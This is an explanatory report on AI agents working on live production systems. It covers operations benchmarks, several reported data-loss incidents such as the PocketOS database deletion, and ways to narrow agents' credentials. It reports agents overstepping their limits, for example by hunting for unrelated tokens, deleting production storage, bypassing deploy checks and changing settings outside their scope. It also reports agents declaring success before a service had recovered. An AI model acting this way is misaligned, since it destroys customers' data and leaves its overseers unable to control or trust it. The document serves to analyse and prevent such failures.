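# Managing capable but inexperienced AI agents that have access to production systems

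## What makes an AI agent capable but inexperienced?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or a cloud provider's programming interface. The model proposes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. Companies first used agents to write software, and many now also let them operate the production systems that run it, where a wrong command can affect customers immediately. Such an agent has usually learned more about servers and databases than any engineer on staff, but has no experience running the company's own systems. Managing it means deciding what it may access, who or what checks its work, where it may practise, and how much remaining risk to accept.

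### A failing login

Suppose an online retailer connects an agent to its systems on a Friday morning, and an engineer types, "Customers cannot log in, please fix it." The agent has a command line and a credential for the customer database. A credential is any password, token or key that lets its holder act on a system. Within a couple of minutes, the agent finds in the logs that the login service cannot store new sessions (the records of who is signed in) because the disk is full. The standard fix is to delete old session records and restart the service, and a table named "sessions_old" takes up half the disk.

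Deleting "sessions_old" and restarting the login service would work at most companies. At this one, the mobile app still writes to "sessions_old" because a migration stopped halfway in spring, and the engineer who ran it has since changed teams. The job blocking the deletion looks stuck, but it belongs to the finance department and is closing the month's accounts. Restarting the login service also signs out the warehouse's handheld scanners, which somebody then has to register again by hand, so by custom nobody restarts it on a Friday.

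The agent has general knowledge of commands, documentation and known failure patterns, but it lacks operational experience. That experience comes from running a particular system and learning how it behaves, how it fails and how people use it. More general knowledge would not have helped much here, because no manual covers the scanners.

The retailer's production system is the live system that its customers and staff depend on. Most companies also keep a staging environment, a copy where engineers try changes first. Deleting the table in staging would have harmed nobody, but it would also have proved little, because staging has no mobile customers, finance job or warehouse. An action's blast radius is how much damage it can do if it is wrong, and this depends largely on the agent's credential. With read-only permission, the agent could have done no worse than misdiagnose the fault, but permission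 to delete tables in production put every customer's account at risk. An overeager action is a step that serves the task but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as killing the finance job to finish the agent's own task, whereas deleting the wrong table is a simple error.

Agents do confuse staging with production, even in a simple setup. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models tasks such as clearing out staging before a new round of tests. In Valkey, one of the databases tested, every connection opens on database number 0, where the experimenters had put the production data. Of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in lasting data loss under default settings, 23 involved an agent emptying production with a command meant for staging. The agents issued the right command without knowing which database they were connected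 to. The experimenters point out that they chose this layout themselves, and a stronger model might have checked first. However, several companies have lost production databases to more capable agents since July 2025.

### The controller's picture of the system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method associated with Nancy Leveson, offers a general account of this kind of mistake. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, chooses its actions using a process model, which is its current picture of the state of whatever it controls. If that picture is wrong or incomplete, the controller can reason correctly from it and still cause an accident.

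*The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) applies the argument to live software. At a given moment, a database may be halfway through a migration while engineers have moved traffic away from it, a new feature is on for some customers, a dependency is running badly, and the on-call engineer has just received an unrelated alert. Some of this appears on dashboards, some consists of decisions colleagues made minutes ago, and some shows only in how the running system behaves. No single document or screen holds the whole state, and whether an action is correct depends on conditions that the code and configuration files leave out, such as a partial outage that can make a normally routine rollout ruinous.

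His example is the 2017 outage of Amazon's S3 storage service, which involved no AI. An operator ran a command from a playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem that the billing process used. A typing error in one input caused the command to remove many more servers than intended. Those servers also supported two other subsystems, one of which held the index of every stored object in the region. Both needed a full restart, which took hours because nobody had restarted them at that scale for years.

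I think the example also shows that experience doesn't guarantee a correct model of the system, since the person with the wrong picture was Amazon's own operator. But experience does provide more ways to correct a wrong model. People who run a system remember the last outage, overhear that finance is closing the books, and know whom to call. An agent has only what its instructions contain and its tools return.

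Companies cannot simply give agents the knowledge they lack, because much of it was never written down. In Google's *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, a podcast on production engineering, Haria, who builds agents for this work, estimates that in 99% of incidents nobody can tell afterwards what the on-call engineer did to fix the problem. The dashboards and logs the engineer looked at may disappear after 20 or 30 days. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) describes the same gap in finance, compliance and customer support, where knowledge of how the work gets done is found in daily practice and conversation. It warns that agents designed without this knowledge behave correctly in ideal scenarios but break down in real ones.

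### Long tasks, little context

The numbers on agents' capability are firmer than those on their inexperience. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given rate, usually half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measure in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on an article in The Information, reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete work that would take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

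METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that somebody with little or no prior context, "like a new hire or freelance contractor", could finish in two hours. An engineer who already knew the project might need far less time. METR (2026) also lists low context as one way its tasks differ from real work, since they stand alone and require no knowledge of an existing codebase. A week-long horizon therefore measures what a model can do on tasks where local experience matters little. Horizons may rise for years without anybody learning how well models do work that depends heavily on that experience.

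Two findings suggest such a difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a part of the update that called for judgment, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than the benchmarks do, and that the gap is growing. His data cover research and other in-house work, which is messier than a benchmark in many ways, so missing context is only one possible explanation for the gap.

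Beckett's explanation begins with how much easier it is to check code than operational decisions. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds and at almost no cost, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward success automatically. It takes hours to see whether an engineer chose the right moment to split a live database across more machines, the conditions will not recur, and the people competent to judge are the on-call engineers. Companies also have little reason to publish their rollout procedures and incident histories, which can reveal weaknesses to competitors and attackers.

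### Tests on operations work

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping large live systems running, including responding to incidents. Researchers have built several benchmarks for it that differ in how much of the job they cover.

The narrowest benchmark, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), tests only diagnosis. It consists of 59 incidents, 40 public and 19 held back, in applications that run on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. The agent receives a saved snapshot of alerts, logs, measurements and a map of the services, and must name the smallest set of components that independently caused the incident. In one public task, customers see failures in the front end of a shop, and the correct answer is a network rule that blocks all the front end's ports. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero on that attempt.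 If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are true causes, so naming two true causes and one wrong component scores two thirds. The headline figure averages three attempts at each incident.

When Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* launched in May 2026, the top three models scored 47%, 46% and 42%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. Longer investigation did not reliably improve scores. In May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, partly because models that investigate for longer tend to mistake coincidental events for causes. Agents resolved only 11.4% of the SRE scenarios in the original *ITBench* (2025), but it was scored differently, so the figures do not form one trend.

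Repairing a running system is a harder test in principle, though scores depend heavily on the fault. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live systems. Success rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% for diagnosis and from 40.4% to 78.5% for repair. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The agents did well on faults in the application itself and much worse on faults in the layers beneath it. When several things had broken at once, they tended to settle on a partial explanation. In *DiagDBench* (2026), a more recent test of database repair, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of eight agents, at 56.24 out of 100.

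The most informative results about inexperience come from *Incident-Arena* by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026). They broke production-style applications in 20 ways and gave each agent an hour to repair the damage while simulated customers kept using the service. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart, protected data stayed intact and the agent changed nothing outside the permitted scope. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of the time.

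Agents usually found a correct first step quickly, in a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of the attempts with usable records they carried out every action in the reference solution. Yet 41% of those attempts still failed. In roughly half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still draining. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, most often because the agent moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe, the same kind of mistake as the Friday restart. In 448 of all 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, usually in a different subsystem from the broken one. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the average pass rate of eight models rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference within the margin of error, while the cost more than doubled. These results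 come from only 20 tasks, 13 of which use the same application.

Real incidents can also overlap and arrive without labels. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty overlapping faults into a live system within an hour and woke the agent every two minutes to look at the accumulated alerts. A third of the score was for grouping alerts correctly, a third for locating the cause and a third for repairing it in time. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules with no AI came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The load was deliberately far above that of an ordinary hour, and the test did not include the strongest models, so the results are better evidence of where agents fail than of how often a frontier agent would.

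These tests all put an agent in an unfamiliar system, but they don't compare the same agent with and without local knowledge, so a low score could equally reflect weak skill or a lack of that knowledge. Human results help a little. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults in PostgreSQL databases and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to general experience of running databases.

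Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, come closest to isolating the effect of missing information. They wrote 69 routine tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of code or silencing an alert, and worded each in 32 ways while keeping the system and the safe action the same. One wording named the exact object, and another asked for "the old one" when several objects would fit. Some wordings placed the action in shared production, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent hit a wrong target, went too far, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Vagueness about the target contributed most to wrong targets, and signs that a mistake could cause widespread damage barely made agents less likely to act.

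The rate should not be applied to ordinary work, because most of the wordings were deliberately vague and the researchers had turned off the prompts that ask a person to confirm each action. Agents could still reply with a question, and the researchers recorded those replies separately. When a local fact was missing, agents mostly made a plausible guess.

### The comparison with a new hire

Managers often describe such an agent as a brilliant new employee. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) trace one version of this comparison to Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who speaks of an "AI intern" that needs a defined role, enough context and continuing evaluation of where it is reliable. They add that the same system can be an expert when it analyses a large dataset and an intern when it meets a new or ambiguous situation. The bank BNY onboards and monitors its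 "digital employees", while people remain accountable. In *AI & Humans*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the practices that improve teams of agents, such as setting a clear objective, stating boundaries and describing the expected output, resemble long-standing advice on delegation.

Comparing an agent to a capable newcomer works well for describing the context it lacks. The comparison helps managers avoid assuming that an agent that writes excellent database queries also knows which database is live. METR used the same comparison to define its unit of measurement.

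The comparison with a new hire holds less well after the first day. A new hire who deletes the wrong table will remember it, probably for the rest of their career. Many agents start each session with only the notes that someone arranged to keep from the last one. One reader of Schneier's essay compared them to an intern who needs retraining after every tea break. Memory files and incident records can replace part of the lost experience, but someone has to write, choose and update them.

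Agents also differ from human newcomers in scale. Schneier and Sanders count it as an advantage that an organisation can add as many agents as it likes, instruct them instantly and have them retry a task in milliseconds. But scale also multiplies the effect of a misunderstanding. A newcomer with a wrong idea about "sessions_old" makes one mistake, fairly slowly, with colleagues nearby, whereas fifty copies of an agent can act on that idea in fifty places before anyone has read the first log entry.

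Fifty people would also have different histories, and some of them would have seen a table with a misleading name before. Copies of one model share their training and, quite possibly, their blind spots. The evidence for shared blind spots is indirect. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, failures clustered by product. The two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5 and several others more often changed things they should have left alone. The tests could not separate the effect of a model from that of the software around it, and they did not examine whether copies fail on the same step. Still, the results suggest that a second copy is a weaker safeguard than a second person with a different background.

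Finally, an agent has no job to lose and no colleagues to face, so it lacks the ordinary pressures that make a new employee careful around production. The people working with it may also be less careful. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which reviewers caught 18% fewer errors when work was labeled as coming from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. They conclude that companies should keep the language of teammates and take the duties that come with it more seriously, but the finding could equally suggest that the label does harm.

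Other writers doubt that rules made for people can work for agents at all. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) observes that company documentation assumes a reader who can interpret an ambiguous sentence, work around a gap, and draw on judgment picked up from colleagues. It proposes writing institutional knowledge directly for agents, in small units that state what to do and which constraints apply. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) proposes a format that combines prose with explicit limits on each judgment, open questions about values, and rules for feedback.

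The two camps agree about what is missing but disagree about whether the remedies that work on people, such as instruction, supervision and gradually widening trust, will work on an agent that doesn't reliably ask when it is unsure. The results of Ji and colleagues support the second camp on that point, since a newcomer whose manager said "delete the old one" would probably ask which one, and the agents mostly went ahead. But rules written for agents are limited by the fact that people can do more than they can readily state, a point that *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* itself takes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. An engineer at the retailer can write "never restart the login service on a Friday" into an agent's instructions in less than a minute, but only if she thinks of the scanners before the agent restarts the service.

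## What has gone wrong when agents reached production systems?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, even though the company had given the agent written safety rules. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the account of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

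### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task in the staging environment, it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the disk storage attached to a service. The software around the model could have prevented what followed by stopping at the failed credential and asking a person what to do. PocketOS relied on instructions, which help only when the model follows them. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, as Crane points out, but none stopped this one.

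To delete the volume, the agent needed a token that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. A sandbox that exposed only the files the task required could have kept the token out of reach. Keeping the token in a separate secrets store that the agent had no permission to open could also have worked, even if the file was in the project's own folder.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production storage. Least privilege would have ruled that out, but Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have applied it. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says Railway already had tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS was using one that covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make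 the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave users more access than they needed.

A token for staging alone could not have touched production, but Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service. The tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in how much of an account they cover, rather than in which operations they allow, so a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

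The agent then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message or email. A dry run would also have helped if it had shown that the volume belonged to production.

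A delay before deletion would have helped even after the mistake. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) records that anyone who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once, and that Railway closed this gap the following week. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Yet Crane writes that when he reported his own loss, Railway's chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

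PocketOS lost its backups along with its data because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. The most recent backup that Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. A recent copy stored off the volume, under a credential the agent could not use, would have limited the deletion to a short interruption. Tom's Hardware describes a similar case in which a developer named Grigorev lost 2.5 years of records, along with the database snapshots he had counted on as backups, until Amazon's support staff helped restore them within about a day.

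Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case of fire or hardware failure, and that the deletion had only made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. So a safeguard built for a different kind of accident saved the data. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

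On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, while PocketOS ran on the old backup. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

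Other reports differ on the day of the deletion and the length of the outage. Euronews (2026) and HotNews' *Confesiunea unui agent AI*, which relays The Guardian, place the deletion on Saturday. Crane's post refers to a Friday afternoon, and NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) dates that post to Saturday, 25 April, so Friday is more likely. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and a two-day recovery. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's "30+ hours", which was how long he had waited for an answer. Nobody has published a measured length for the outage.

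### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it had been given. Many news reports quoted the reply at length. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells access-control software, calls the reply revealing and concludes that the incident was an access-control failure.

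His conclusion may be right, but the confession is weak evidence for it. The model wrote the confession after the deletion, using a conversation that by then contained the commands, the rules and a question that invited an explanation. It could have produced a fluent account of carelessness whatever had led to the deletion.

Parts of the reply are easy to check against a log of the session, which would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation before sending its request. The log would not show whether a guess about staging caused the request. The reply also overstates the agent's fault in one respect. The rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so read literally it did not cover deleting a storage volume.

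Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews an agent's commands before they run. The engineers hide the agent's remarks from this reviewer because an agent can generate persuasive reasons for a bad action. To find out what caused the deletion at PocketOS, somebody would have to repeat the task many times from the same starting point, changing one condition at a time, for example by removing the token or rewording the rule.

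Railway confirms that the agent used an account-wide token it found on the user's machine and called the deletion command on a production volume, so the main facts don't depend on the confession. Crane is the only source for what happened before that, including the staging task and the credential mismatch. Tom's Hardware noted in its report on the recovery that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

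### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour:** the agent is trying to help but exceeds its authority.
- **Honest mistakes:** the agent misjudges the blast radius, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- **Prompt injection:** somebody has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's.
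- **A misaligned model:** the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its own agents, and most of the examples it has published from that log involve overeager agents. One agent hit a login error during a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Another tried to deploy software and, when a preliminary check failed, tried again with an option that skips the check.

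The log also contains cases that look more like honest mistakes. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

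Honest mistakes and overeager actions overlap. Anthropic says an agent deleted remote branches because it misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake, but Anthropic classes the incident as overeager. The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Better information can prevent an honest mistake, since an agent that knows a table is live has no reason to clear it out as test data. An overeager agent may already know what it is touching, so better information may not stop it.

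PocketOS probably belongs in both categories. Nobody had asked the agent to look for a token or delete anything, so it clearly went beyond its task. If it thought the production volume was a staging one, it also made an honest mistake, but the main evidence for that belief is the agent's confession.

Some accidents involve little initiative by the agent. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his syllabus and a year of notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* treats this as a plain accident, unlike the PocketOS case. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox.

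### Three other reported deletions

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit wiped a production database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Will Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The Information reports that the customer had not given permission for the deletion. The agent exceeded its authority by deleting live data during a freeze, even if it misidentified the data, so this is mainly a case of overeager behaviour.

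The database loss reported with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is the clearest honest mistake among these incidents. A developer had connected the agent directly to the production database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. According to Alexander Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, the agent then used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to databases, to compare two versions of the structure. For this Prisma needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which it replays all past changes, and the agent gave it the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

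Madden, who writes for Prisma's maker, explains that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma therefore wiped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes. Two tables were missing from that list and disappeared altogether. The agent then reported, without being asked, that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site.

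Everything known about this case seems to come from the developer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports: a pseudonymous Reddit post and two later write-ups of the same event. The database dates the incident to 28 July. One of the write-ups puts it in early August, which can't be right because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

The evidence is weaker still that an AI agent deleted a television series in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. The newspaper's unnamed sources claimed that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Nobody disputes the loss. Aftonbladet put it at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's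 *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, and the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived.

TV4 disputes the agent's role, though its explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing of an AI explanation, then its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an AI agent had acted independently, and finally TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff "and not AI". Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes Lindqvist as calling the AI story untrue, whereas Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that she did not rule AI out.

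Several of these statements could be true together, because giving an agent too much access is also a human error. But TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Until one of them publishes more, it is unclear whether an agent was involved, and there is no point in naming a cause.

None of these incidents shows signs of planted instructions or of an agent with a goal of its own. When Anthropic published its four causes, it wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. It was more guarded in October 2026, when, according to Observator News, it warned that models given impossible tasks may use unintended and sometimes misaligned strategies to complete them.

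### Amazon's outage and the dispute over blame

The argument about human error and AI error had already come up at Amazon after part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, was down for 13 hours in December 2025. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* summarises a Financial Times report in which four sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes without oversight, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages within a few months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

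Amazon blamed the employee who was using the tool. Its statement attributed the outage to misconfigured access controls, and the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It described AI's involvement as a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also stressed that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. But Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

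Amazon has a stake in its account because it sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources for the other account were anonymous. If the sources are right about what Kiro did, the outage looks like the result of overeager behaviour, since rebuilding an environment is a drastic way to fix most faults. But nobody has published the instruction the engineer gave, so it's hard to know how far the agent went beyond it.

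The two explanations are compatible, because the agent chose to delete the environment and its wide permissions allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But if an agent would choose deletion more often than an engineer with the same access and the same fault to fix, then the involvement of AI was not a coincidence and contributed to the outage, even though the permissions were also wrong. Neither Amazon nor its critics have published such a comparison.

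The argument that any tool could have caused the damage works well for the July database loss, because Prisma would have emptied the database for anyone who entered the wrong address. It works less well for PocketOS. Few engineers, and no ordinary script, would respond to a credential problem in staging by searching unrelated files for a token and using it to delete a storage volume. Railway similarly argues that a human hesitates before a bad command, while an agent calls the next tool. But people don't always hesitate, as the mistyped command behind Amazon's 2017 storage outage showed.

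In the PocketOS case, almost everybody involved placed the main blame elsewhere. Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway. Computing reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. Railway accepted that its API should have had a delay, but also emphasized the token that the customer had left on a computer. The security companies that ITPro interviewed, which sell access-control products, saw it as an access problem. Madden argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than agents, in an article introducing a new version of his company's tool.

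Self-interest doesn't make any of the people arguing about blame wrong. The deletion required an agent that would go beyond its task, a token within its reach, excessive permissions on that token, and an API that deleted data immediately. Removing any one of these would have saved the database that Friday, and the dispute is partly about which one to remove. Permissions are easier to change than the model's behaviour, which is a good practical reason to start with them, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour was irrelevant.

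### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Cyera, a data security company, has counted 188 such cases. We can't calculate a failure rate from that count because nobody knows how many tasks agents have done on production systems. If they have done a million, about one task in 5,300 failed. If they have done a billion, the figure is about one in 5.3 million.

The count is also unreliable, mainly because cases that get publicity are more likely to be included in a collection. Crane's post had 6 million views within three days, according to NDTV, while the customer who lost a volume through the same Railway API on 13 April got one reply on a support forum. A company that loses data and restores it from a backup the same afternoon has little reason to tell anybody. Aaron Rose of Check Point, another security company, told ITPro that many more incidents are unfolding quietly in businesses around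 the world. That is plausible, but he gave no figures, and his company benefits if people believe it.

Cases that become public are often hard to count consistently. The three reports in the July entry could look like three sources, but they all trace back to one person. Editors could reasonably disagree about whether to include the Swedish television series and the Amazon outage, since the broadcaster and Amazon both deny that AI was to blame. A company that sells protection against such incidents also has a motive to include doubtful cases. Cyera's total may be a sound count of reported cases, but a manager can't use it to estimate how likely the next deletion is.

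Some entries also stay wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary dated 27 April that lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane announced the same day that the data had been recovered. A damage total based on such entries would include a permanent loss that did not happen.

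Collections of incidents are poor evidence about safeguards for a related reason. In nearly every case described here, the agent had broad access to production. Following the steps of any single case usually shows where narrower access would have stopped the agent and prevented the loss. But the collections leave out companies where an agent tried something similar and a restricted token stopped it, as well as companies with broad access and no accidents so far. Without both groups, nobody can calculate how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

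A company can calculate a failure rate from its own records if it logs every action its agents take in production and every action that a person or an automated check stopped. It would then have both the number of failures and the total number of actions. The rate would apply only to that company's systems, current model and chosen permissions, so the company would need to recalculate it whenever one of them changed.

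## How can an agent's credentials be limited without stopping its work?

The quickest way to give an agent access to production is to let it use an engineer's login. At the retailer with the failing login service, an engineer's login might let her restart any service, stop any job and delete any table. She knows about the warehouse scanners, so she doesn't restart the login service on a Friday, but the system would let her. The company in effect trusts her to leave most of her permissions unused. An agent that uses her login gets all of those permissions but not her knowledge of when to avoid using them.

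Accounts often have permissions they don't use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, would remove most of the unused permissions, but companies rarely apply it strictly to people. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, attributes this to the labour of changing an employee's access for every task, which leads companies to give each job role one fixed set of permissions. Software can issue and withdraw an agent's credentials in seconds, which makes access per task practical if a person or program can tell in advance what the task needs.

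### A separate identity with narrower permissions

In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Zorz (2026) interviews Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax. Thakker rules out letting agents use a person's login, partly because the agent's actions then look the same as the person's. He would give every agent its own identity. An agent that works for the whole business would act under that identity alone. For example, one that sorts support tickets could read the queue but change only labels and routing. An agent working for one engineer would also attach her identity to each request, and the system would allow only actions that both have permission to take. An agent without permission to restart services therefore couldn't restart them, even if the engineer could.

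A separate identity achieves little if the company gives it administrator rights. The identity's access needs to be limited to certain operations as well as certain systems. The tokens available to PocketOS apparently had no limits on operations. Read-only access is the simplest such limit and suits diagnosis, but it doesn't let the agent fix anything. For infrastructure work, Thakker would let the agent write a change and run a plan that shows its effects, but the change would go through the same review as an engineer's before being applied.

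Parkinson and colleagues show how the access an agent needs can change from one task to the next, using the example of a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting service GitHub. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. A newer type of token can restrict the assistant to those two, but the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository.

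One option is to give the agent credentials that expire. GitHub lets an approved app obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Expiry mostly limits the harm from forgotten and leaked credentials, such as a token created for one job and left in a file. It does little about a mistake made while the credential still works, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Thakker warns that a short-lived token also gives little protection if the agent can reach a refresh token, because the agent can use it to obtain new tokens indefinitely.

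A proxy goes further by keeping the secret away from the agent. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which checks the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for that call, attaches it and forwards the request. An agent that searches the disk for tokens then finds nothing useful. But Thakker points out that a proxy concentrates authority without reducing it. If the proxy attaches an administrator's credential to whatever the agent sends, the agent can delete a database without ever seeing the password. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs can't show which of them acted. The proxy therefore needs a list of what each agent may do.

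### Access to fix one slow query

Suppose the retailer's order-history page has become slow, and an engineer asks an agent to speed up the database query behind it. The usual fix is to add an index, a structure that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table.

With a standing administrator token, the agent can examine the query and create the index in one session. It can also delete an existing index that looks unused, stop the finance job because it competes for the disk, or alter any other table. The token will still work next month, when nobody remembers issuing it. Three narrow grants could cover the same repair:

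| Grant | What it allows | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Read query statistics and execution plans in production | 60 minutes |
| Rehearse | Create and remove indexes in staging | 60 minutes |
| Repair | Create one named index on the orders table in production | 20 minutes |

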